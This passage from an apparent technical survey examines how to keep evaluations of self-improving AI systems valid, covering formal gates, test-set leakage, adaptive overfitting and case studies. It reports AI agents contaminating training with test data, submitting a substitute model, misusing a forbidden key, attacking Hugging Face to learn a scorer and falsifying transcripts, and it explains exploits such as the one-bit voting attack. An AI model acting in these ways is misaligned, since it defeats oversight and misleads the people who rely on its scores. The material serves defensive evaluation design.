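Formal methods can also check the acceptance rule itself. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, does this for Antahkarana, a software system for running AI agents that can improve themselves. Soni models its acceptance gate as a procedure with 72 possible inputs, and a program checks five *invariants*, or rules that must always hold, on every one of them:

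- The gate adopts a change only if it brings a strict, verified gain and has passed adversarial testing.
- The system can't edit the gate's acceptance criteria.
- The owner can reverse any adoption in one step.
- The gate never adopts a change on the basis of stale tests alone.
- The decision depends on externally verified correctness and never on the model's own confidence.

The model has only 72 inputs, so checking all of them is a complete proof about the model. A checker that approved everything would also report success, so Soni built five deliberately broken gates, each violating one invariant. The checker found a counterexample for each gate.

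The proof shows that the modeled gate follows its rules whatever inputs it receives, but not that the inputs are true. One input records whether the candidate has made a verified gain, and it comes from a test that can be wrong. If a candidate that is no better than the incumbent scores higher by luck, a gate that satisfies all five invariants could still promote it. The invariants also require fresh tests, but they can't ensure that those tests resemble real work or are graded accurately.

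The formal model can also differ from the software that actually runs. Soni uses monitors to look for differences, but acknowledges that they check only a sample of events. In one run with a real model, the loop raised accuracy on held-out tasks from 20% to 70%. The gate also rejected a candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single run, and all the results come from Soni's own tests.

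### Why no gate can avoid both errors in general

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can promote every candidate that is better and reject every one that is not, if the gate must always finish and the candidates can be any programs.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The incumbent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now suppose that a perfect gate $V$ exists. A proposer can then build a candidate $q$ that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

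$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q \end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false promotion. If the gate rejects $q$, $q$ outputs 1 and the gate has missed a real improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so no perfect gate exists. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code as $q$ does.

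Several obvious remedies fail. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can't even reliably find one improvement in a list that contains some. A gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate can't exist either, because a computer could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, producing the perfect gate already ruled out. Keeping the gate secret may prevent the proposer from constructing $q$, but a candidate that defeats the gate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, so it leaves open whether such a gate works.

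The result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any actual loop will fail. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their basic theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no procedure can decide every such question about what programs do. A gate can easily avoid either error alone, by rejecting everything to prevent false promotions or accepting everything to avoid missing improvements. The Gödel machine, a more useful one-sided design, makes no false promotions if its axioms are correct, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

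The guarantees return if the owner limits how long each candidate may run, how many candidates the proposer may submit, and how long the proposer may take to generate each one. The gate can then run every candidate up to the time limit and choose one that scores higher than the incumbent. The self-referring candidate no longer works because running the whole gate inside itself would exceed its time limit, so it scores 0.

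Most practical loops already have such limits. But the restored guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how far that score can diverge from true performance. Suppose an incumbent solves all 100 tasks, but always too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one task fast enough to count, but leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 updates, the measured score is 50, but the program can solve only 50 tasks. This happens even though the gate correctly judges every change in the measured score and nobody tries to cheat it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

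### Where formal checks don't reach

A formal check needs a precise statement of what counts as success, and much of what people want from an AI system has no such statement. The coding agent can prove that a function returns the right date, but not that its patch is easy to maintain or that users will like the result. Mathematics has the same difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's proofs are almost certainly correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts will need time to judge which ideas in them are new.

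A proof about a real environment depends on an accurate model of that environment. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) applies formal checks to the design of computer hardware. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the first design files. Later steps, which turn those files into a circuit layout, rely on other checking programs because no general tool could translate the hardware language into Lean. Even a complete chain of proofs would cover only the design, so a manufactured chip could still have a physical defect.

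A proof also doesn't cover side effects that the specification leaves out. The sorting routine could return a correctly sorted list and still fill the disk with temporary files. A post on kirancodes.me describes a similar problem with lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), an online discussion, quotes the post's conclusion that two bugs turned up outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

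## Sealing the evaluation: who holds the tasks, and how information gets out

A proof checker can grade a system that has read every theorem in the test, because knowing a theorem's statement doesn't make a faulty proof valid. A test made from a sample of bug reports lacks that protection, so its owner has to know which people and companies hold copies, and every route by which tasks, answers or grading details could reach the self-improvement loop.

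### How protected tasks escape

How protected information leaks depends partly on what the loop changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares loops that train a model's weights, choose among several outputs, or rewrite a prompt. When a loop trains weights, protected tasks can get into the training data, or developers can use the protected score to decide which saved version of the model to keep. Suppose instead that the coding agent writes eight patches for each bug and a ranking program picks one. The model may never see a protected task, but someone may have tuned the ranking program on those tasks. A loop that rewrites a prompt can copy test cases, expected answers and a grader's critiques into it almost word for word.

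These differences affect how an owner can find a leak. Anyone who reads the agent's instruction file will notice a copied test case. Nobody can read weights that way, so the owner has to probe the model for memorized text, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A tuned ranking program contains no task text, so only fresh tasks would expose the leak.

A prompt can contain information about the test that people miss when they read it. Wahi describes a production system where one prompt rewrite raised the share of explanations that matched a judge's standard from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Limiting the size of each edit only partly prevents this, because many small edits can add up to a lot of test-specific text. Wahi's paper offers arguments and a small worked calculation but no new experiments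 on language models, so it doesn't establish how common each kind of leak is.

For the coding agent, the main routes are these:

| Route | How a task could get out | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers fine-tune the model on a folder that contains protected bugs | Encrypt the task files, keep the key on the test machine, and plant a marker string in each file | Someone has to manage the keys, and a paraphrased copy loses the marker |
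| Choice of saved version | A developer keeps whichever version scores best on the reporting set | Choose versions with other tasks | The owner needs more tasks |
| Prompts | The agent copies a test case or a critique into its instructions | Return no critiques, and search each new instruction for task text | The proposer learns less from a failure |
| Error messages | A failed test prints the answer it expected | Return one of a few fixed codes | Engineers can't easily tell a broken test from a bad patch |
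| Logs | The agent reads transcripts of earlier tests | Keep them under a separate account that records every access | Debugging takes longer, and someone has to review the access records |
| Internet | The agent finds the fix online, or puts the bug report into a search | Cut off the network during tests | The test can't cover work that needs the web |
| Model provider's records | The company that hosts the model stores the questions it receives | Get the company to agree to keep nothing, or run the model on the owner's machines | The owner can't easily verify the agreement, and many strong models run only on their makers' servers |

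A *marker string* is a random sequence of characters that appears only in the task files. If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the files were probably in its training data. Wahi also describes tasks whose recorded answer is deliberately wrong. A system that solves such a task itself shouldn't give that answer, so a pass suggests that it had access to the answer key. Both methods can miss a leak, and a coincidence or a grader bug can also cause a pass on a task with a wrong answer. Wahi therefore treats such a pass as a reason to investigate and keeps these tasks out of the ordinary score.

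The owner can close several of these routes by having another party hold the tasks, grade the answers, and return only the result to the loop. But that party still has to send the questions to the model being tested, and the party's interests start to matter.

### ARC Prize's three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. It publishes some of its tasks and divides the rest into a semi-private set and a private set. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set and uses the private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, to decide its competition.

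ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because it has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test the company's model. It requires every provider to agree to retain no data, and it turns off web search during these tests because a search could put a task on the web. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores start to catch up, the semi-private tasks may be leaking. The gap becomes hard to interpret as models improve, because it also closes when a model can solve nearly all the tasks in both sets.

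ARC Prize uses the same comparison to screen outside submissions. It accepts a score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's 2024 *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives examples from ARC-AGI-1. A program that had won a 2020 competition scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones, so it would fail the current check. An entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. Overfitting may not explain all of the older program's drop, because the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are easier, and Claude 3.5 also fell from 21% to 14%. A system that had learned both sets would pass the check, because its two scores would agree.

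In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, the public standings were based on the semi-private set, and the private set decided the winners. Under the contest rules, entrants who wanted prize money had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores, so they couldn't use the private result to revise an entry or to decide whether to disclose it.

AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors. Its policy gives donors no access to the hidden tasks and no power to delay results, and board members and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. It runs each configuration once, spending at most $10,000. A company could ask for a test of its finished model under these terms, but it couldn't send in 100 candidates and promote the best. An outside tester like this can provide a reporting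 set, but the owner of a loop still has to arrange a sealed acceptance set some other way.

### FrontierMath and the customer with the answers

When OpenAI presented its o3 model, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, where other leading models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until that day. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI wrote on the discussion page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the safeguard against training on them was a verbal agreement. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the o3 score had no way to check whether it had.

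According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. In response to the dispute, Epoch AI said it was completing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how the problems were later divided and how GPT-5.4 Pro scored on each part. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

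| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | What OpenAI has | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, open to OpenAI | 237 | Statements and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Statements only | 42% |
| Tier 4, open to OpenAI | 28 | Statements and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 55% |

If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the problems that OpenAI can see. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but 30 points lower in Tier 4, and Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. With 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, so the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more and could easily miss a moderate leak.

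Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI can see and 50% of the held-out problems. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a leak. Epoch AI could check this by testing models from companies that have seen neither set. If those models show the same gap, difficulty probably explains it. If OpenAI's models do better on the problems OpenAI can see than that gap predicts, the excess would point to a leak.

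The held-out problems are also less secret than the division suggests, because testing a model means sending it the problems. Epoch AI ran the GPT-5.2 Pro test by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers received the statements of even the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, though not their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes another set of runs in which the models could search the web. Epoch AI considers this fair because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too. But a search query can reveal part of a problem, so ARC Prize forbids web search.

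Epoch AI changed its approach for a newer collection of problems that nobody has solved. According to its *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, anyone may pay for access to the programs that check solutions, on the same terms, and no customer can buy exclusive access. This prevents any single customer from having an advantage through privileged access. Sharing these programs is also less risky than sharing an answer key, since no solutions exist yet.

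### When agents could reach the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The agents could run the evaluation as they worked and had access to the internet, where most of these benchmarks are public. Written rules prohibited them from training on test data, altering the grading software or submitting a different model. An AI judge examined the code from every run afterwards, and any run that trained on test data or submitted a different model received the untrained model's score.

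In an expanded round of tests, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. It also caught one agent submitting a ready-made model from the original developer after its own training had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents seem better at finding ways around the rules. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags, so that conclusion rests largely on one agent. The judge may also have missed some violations and flagged some runs that followed the rules.

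Some of the contamination may have been accidental. The public copy of one benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them as training data. Other violations clearly broke instructions the agent had understood. In one run, the same agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use a supplied access key to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see. The agent had the key only because it ran the grading itself, and the grading called an outside model. If a separate machine had done the grading, the agent would not have needed the key.

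In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's earlier account, as The Decoder reported it, the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

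Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They had worked out the expected answers by illegitimate means, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't built that check. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted the answers, and the evaluation would have recorded successes on impossible tasks. The seal therefore has to cover the scorer as well as the answers. Checking tasks for errors beforehand also removes one reason for agents to attack the seal. An owner who knows that some tasks are impossible can also use them as traps, as Wahi describes.

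METR based its conclusion about motive on the agents' recorded reasoning, which was hard to examine. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, though they say these agents were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it is a good reason to keep access logs on a machine the agent can't write to.

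Someone then has to decide how to score a compromised run, and that decision can change the result greatly. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. The owner of a loop should settle this in the acceptance rule before the first test, for example by rejecting any candidate that gained access to protected tasks.

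Rejecting that candidate may not be enough. Pu and colleagues warn that later versions can inherit sensitive information from earlier ones. If the coding agent saved notes on a protected bug three versions ago, every version since may have them. The owner then has to go back to the last version before the leak and replace the exposed tasks.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The main objection to sealed tests is that outsiders can't find faulty questions they can't read. On May 11, 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After further human review, the revision described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems. By then, companies had been reporting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half, since Epoch AI announced the benchmark.

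However, an owner who publishes the tasks gives up secrecy with no guarantee that anyone will find the errors. SWE-bench Verified was public, yet models had memorized parts of it by the time OpenAI reported its flaws.

Publishing a small sample lets outsiders check the problems while exposing few of them. The twelve public FrontierMath problems are less than 4% of the total, but a random sample of that size could have revealed how wrong the original error estimate was. Three or more of the twelve would be faulty about 5% of the time if 7% of all the problems had errors, and about 94% of the time if 42% did. The sample has to be random, because an owner who chooses which problems to publish will probably check those more carefully. Readers also need to know enough mathematics to recognize a mistake.

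The owner can also publish each set after retiring it. If outsiders find faulty tasks, the owner can rescore the saved versions without them and see which promotions were still justified. Retiring sets requires a steady supply of new tasks. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write business tasks around rules specific to one company, such as when an invoice expires. The system produced 120 new tasks in under two days. Six AI reviewers checked each group of tasks, including whether the answers appeared only in a separate folder. The first 120 tasks had covered sales, business administration and finance, while the new ones covered healthcare, law and data work, so the experiment doesn't show that a regenerated set would measure the same ability as the one it replaced.

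Sometimes people outside an evaluation publish the answers before a model is tested. The conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are public, so anyone can publish a proof. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, OpenAI solved many of them at once in October 2026, when it released more than 700 proofs. Later models may train on those proofs, and because a proof checker accepts memorized proofs as readily as new ones, a valid proof would no longer show that the model could have found it.

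Independent reviewers can inspect the tasks or the results without making them public. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its scoring, data security and publication standards, but not every result. METR examined a single case in more depth, with three investigators spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted API credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

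METR also acknowledges that, while drafting the report, its investigators kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Any invited reviewer faces this pressure, though a reviewer whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill would face less of it.

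AI reviewers have no such relationship to protect. Epoch AI used one that flagged errors the experts who vetted FrontierMath had missed. But unless the owner runs the model on its own machines, every protected task it reviews passes through another provider's servers.

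## How repeated access turns a holdout into development feedback

Even if the owner closes all these routes, so that no task, answer or transcript leaves the test machine, the loop still has to receive the decisions about which candidates won. Those decisions depend on the protected tasks, so over enough rounds a candidate can become tuned to the acceptance set through these decisions alone. Even without this tuning, a loop can report false gains just by keeping whichever version scores highest.

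### Gains from selection alone

Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of selection with a *null loop*, in which every proposal is exactly as good as the starting version. The loop scores the starting version and then each proposal, and promotes any proposal that beats the incumbent's score, so the incumbent always has the highest score so far.

Because all the versions are equally good, luck alone decides which one scores highest. The first proposal beats the starting version with probability 1/2. The second has to be the highest of three scores, which has probability 1/3, and the 99th has to be the highest of 100. The expected number of promotions from 99 proposals is

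$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The log shows about four promotions, each with a better score than the last, although nothing has improved.

The reported gain depends on the noise in the scores. For a version that solves 60% of tasks, the score on 500 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, so the average reported gain is 5.5 points. On fresh tasks with an unbiased grader, the expected gain is zero. The inflation from selection alone grows slowly with the number of proposals. With 1,000 proposals instead of 99, the loop makes about 6.5 promotions and the reported gain is 7.1 points.

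These figures assume that the errors of different versions are independent, as if each version attempted its own 500 tasks, but in a real loop they all attempt the same 500. An easy set then raises every score without affecting the comparison. If every pair of versions disagrees on 10% of the tasks, the average reported gain falls to 2.5 points. The number of promotions changes little, because the sum above assumes only that each version is equally likely to score highest. Ties lower it slightly, because a version must beat the incumbent to be promoted. If all versions give the same result on every task, the loop promotes none.

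Real proposers also tend to edit the incumbent instead of starting over, so each candidate inherits the incumbent's lucky results. Suppose each edit to the coding agent changes its behavior on one randomly chosen task out of the 500 in the test, which it then solves with the usual probability of 60%. Across all possible bugs, each edit breaks as many fixes as it adds, so true performance stays at 60%. The loop keeps an edit only if it turns a failure on the test into a success. After 99 edits, it has promoted about 22 and gained 4.5 points on the test. After 1,000 edits, the agent scores 88% on the test, compared with 67% for the best version from a null loop with independent errors.

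Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not a limit on what real loops do. To measure the effect in a particular loop, they suggest running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help, so that any gain is spurious. For the coding agent, the unhelpful proposals could be rewordings of its instructions that leave the meaning unchanged.

### One bit at a time

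A proposer can gain far more if it combines what it learns from many candidates, even when it learns only whether each one passed.

For example, a proposer might face a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions on a subject it knows nothing about. It writes 100 programs, each of which assigns a fixed, random answer to every possible question. The owner reports only whether each program got more than half of the test questions right. The proposer reverses all the answers of the programs that failed, then submits a final program that answers each question with the majority answer of the 100.

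The final program scores about 60% on the test, for the following reasons:

1. A random program gets 500 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/2$, or 15.8. Its score typically misses 500 by about 12.6 questions in one direction or the other.
2. Reversing the losers moves every program to the lucky side. The average program now gets 512.6 questions right, or 51.26%.
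3. On any one test question, each of the 100 programs is therefore right with probability 0.5126. The expected number of correct votes is 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5.
4. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the 50 votes needed for a tie, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

On a new question, the reversals are no help because they depended only on the test questions. The final program is right half the time. For $k$ programs and $n$ questions, with $k$ well below $n$, the score on the test is about

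$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The proposer received only one bit per program. If the owner had instead revealed every score and the proposer had picked the best program, that program would have scored about 54%. So hiding the scores doesn't make a test safe to reuse without limit. A standard significance test wouldn't detect the problem, because 60% is more than six standard errors above chance.

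A developer could make the same mistake innocently, because taking a vote among several versions is a common way to make a system more reliable. If the proposer had discarded the programs that failed and taken a vote among the 50 or so that passed, the result would still have scored about 57%.

The false gain grows with the square root of the number of programs, so quadrupling the programs roughly doubles it. With 1,000 programs, the same as the number of questions, the vote would score about 79%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the same square-root rate for the error of ordinary competition leaderboards.

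The example depends on every program facing the same pass mark. Passing and failing were about equally likely, so each answer carried nearly a full bit of information. In a promotion loop, the pass mark rises whenever a candidate is promoted. The null loop makes only about four promotions in 99 decisions, so most of its decisions are predictable rejections that reveal little.

A proposer can get around the rising pass mark if it controls which version each candidate is compared against. Some leaderboards release a new score only when an entrant clearly beats their own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that entrants can defeat this protection by opening a new account for every submission. Similarly, a proposer in a self-improvement loop could test every candidate against the original version instead of the current one. The choice of comparison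 version should therefore be outside the update boundary.

### Counting the candidates a loop could have tested

Because yes-or-no decisions carry so little information, the owner can calculate a limit on how far they can distort the scores. If the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed before the run, the first candidate is fixed too. The second is one of two possibilities, depending on whether the loop promoted the first, and the third is one of four. The owner could in principle list every possible candidate without looking at the acceptance set.

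The protected tasks determine which path the loop takes through the tree, but they don't affect what the tree contains. Ordinary statistics therefore apply to each candidate in the tree, provided that the owner allows for all of them at once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states this in general terms. If the results so far fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possibilities for the next analysis, and the chance that at least one of them misleads is at most $2^k$ times the chance for one.

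The earlier calculation from Hoeffding's inequality works here too, with the $N$ candidates in the tree in place of the $T$ versions. Only scores that are too high matter now, so the 2 inside the logarithm drops out. With $n$ tasks and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the most that any score can exceed true performance is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A loop that rarely promotes a candidate has a much smaller tree, because its history is just a list of the rounds with promotions. Sun and colleagues count $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories before round $t$, where $p$ is the number of promotions so far and $K$ is the number of candidates per round. With one candidate per round, 100 rounds and at most three promotions, the tree contains about 4.1 million candidates. Without a limit on promotions, it contains about $2^{100}$.

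The table gives the resulting limits for 2,000 tasks, 100 rounds, one candidate per round and 95% confidence. The five-signal row is based on the system by Hubis and colleagues, which shows developers one of five levels of overfitting after each test.

| What the proposer learns | Candidates the loop could have tested | Most that a score can overstate the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all candidates were fixed in advance | 100 | 4.4 points |
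| Promotion decisions, with at most 3 promotions | 4.1 million | 6.7 points |
| Promotion decisions, with at most 10 promotions | 161 trillion | 9.4 points |
| Promotion decisions, with no limit on promotions | about $10^{30}$ | 13.4 points |
| One of five signals per round | about $10^{69}$ | 20.2 points |
| The exact score in every round | about $10^{327}$ | 43.5 points |

The number of candidates appears inside a logarithm, so increasing it from 100 to 4.1 million adds only 2.3 points. The owner has to choose the limit on promotions before the run, because picking whichever row fits the finished log would weaken the 95% guarantee.

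If the loop reveals exact scores, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Revealing results for individual tasks weakens it further, because a single round can then reveal up to 2,000 bits.

These figures are limits, and most loops will do much better. But they reflect more than cautious mathematics. For the 1,000-question test, the same formula allows the final program's score to be up to 19 points too high, and the majority vote's score was 10 points too high.

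*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this kind of counting to AI agents that train machine-learning models. An agent learns only whether each model it submits beats its best so far, and the run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

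Counting also shows that reusing one set can require far fewer tasks than using a fresh set every round. Scoring 100 versions to within 2 points took about 1.04 million tasks with fresh sets. If the loop returns only promotion decisions, a single reused set of about 91,000 tasks gives the same guarantee, and about 24,000 are enough if there are at most three promotions. With no limit on promotions, each additional round requires about 870 more tasks in the reused set, compared with more than 10,000 for a fresh set. Hubis and colleagues likewise found that reuse with limited feedback can require a tenth as many tasks as fresh sets.

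All of this depends on two assumptions that Sun and colleagues state: the acceptance set played no part in development, and the proposer learns nothing from it except the promotion decisions. An engineer who looks at the acceptance scores and adjusts the proposer halfway through a run adds branches that the count leaves out. A test that stops early when a candidate does badly can also add uncounted branches, because the proposer may infer the size of the failure from the running time.

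### Why no method can answer every question

An owner might want to return accurate scores and reuse the test indefinitely. In the theory of adaptive data analysis, each request for a score is a *query* for how often something is true across the whole task distribution, such as how often a candidate succeeds.

If someone fixes the queries in advance, plain averages over $n$ tasks stay accurate for a number of queries that grows exponentially with $n$. When each query can depend on earlier answers, plain averages can fail after about $n$ queries, as the majority vote shows. Adding noise chosen to hide whether any particular task is in the sample can keep the answers accurate for about $n^2$ queries.

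*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer much more than $n^3$ adaptive queries from $n$ samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about $n^2$, so the noisy methods are close to the best possible. Both results assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography.

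The proofs describe an attacker who extracts the hidden tasks from the answers. The proofs rely on *fingerprinting codes*, which were invented to trace pirated copies of films or software to their buyers. The attacker asks a series of designed queries, and accurate answers reveal one of the hidden tasks. Encryption prevents the method that answers the queries from recognizing the attack. Hardt and Ullman's attacker uses about $n^2$ queries to find each task, or about $n^3$ in all. Steinke and Ullman use a better code that finds nearly all the tasks with about $n^2$ queries in total. Once the attacker knows the tasks, it can ask about something common among them but rare elsewhere, and the answer will be wrong.

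No way of reporting scores can make a finite test stay valid through unlimited queries from every possible proposer. The theorems describe how the limit grows with $n$ but don't give a safe number of rounds, so an owner with 2,000 tasks can't conclude that 4 million queries are safe. They also assume that the attacker knows the exact distribution the tasks come from, and that the tasks are detailed enough that the sample can't cover all the possibilities. Bug reports easily meet the second condition, but no proposer knows the exact distribution of next month's bugs.

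The theorems also concern methods that must answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt avoid the limit with a leaderboard that keeps an accurate score only for the best entry so far and reveals almost nothing about the others. A promotion decision requires even less information, since the owner only needs to know whether a candidate beats the incumbent.

### Ordinary proposers and worst cases

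A worst-case guarantee must cover a proposer that submits random programs and combines them to exploit the test. Most proposers instead submit changes they have some reason to think will help. In Sun and colleagues' live loops, for example, the simplest scheme overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points on average after 200 rounds on 2,000 tasks.

Bertran and colleagues propose that such gaps are small because successful designs are usually simple to describe. They had one AI agent develop a model using validation scores, then compressed its strategy into a short prompt. A fresh agent received the prompt and the training data but had no access to the validation set. Prompts of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, were largely enough to reproduce the original performance, and for one small language model 16 tokens were enough. What the first agent had learned from the validation set could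 evidently be expressed as a few familiar choices, such as the number of layers and the batch size.

This helps explain how ordinary agents behave, but it is a weaker guarantee of that behavior. If the owner counts every possible 32-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula still allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose because it treats all strings of tokens as equally likely, when the prompts come from a much smaller set of sensible ones. Nobody yet knows how to measure that smaller set reliably.

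When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on the validation set than on the holdout. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce that advantage from short prompts, which suggests that it came from details of the validation examples.

A self-improvement loop may move its proposer from the first kind of behavior toward the second. If the loop can edit the proposer and keeps the edits that lead to higher scores, it favors any behavior that exploits the acceptance set, even if nobody asked for it. An owner who has watched the original proposer behave well for 50 rounds therefore has little evidence about the proposer the loop will use in round 500.

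## How much overfitting has been measured

Guarantees that cover every possible proposer are of little use for predicting how much a typical one will overfit, so researchers have measured overfitting directly by testing systems on fresh data after long use of an old test set. On older benchmarks, they found much less overfitting than the theory allows. Recent studies of AI agents have had more mixed results, partly because researchers count several different failures as overfitting.

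### ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. But the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too, and improvements on the old test set largely carried over.

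A drop like this can mean that the new tasks are harder or that the old set is worn out. The two causes leave different patterns, as these invented scores for three versions of the coding agent illustrate:

| Version | Old set | Fresh set, if its tasks are just harder | Fresh set, if the old set is worn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 50 | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| 100 | 80% | 68% | 64% |

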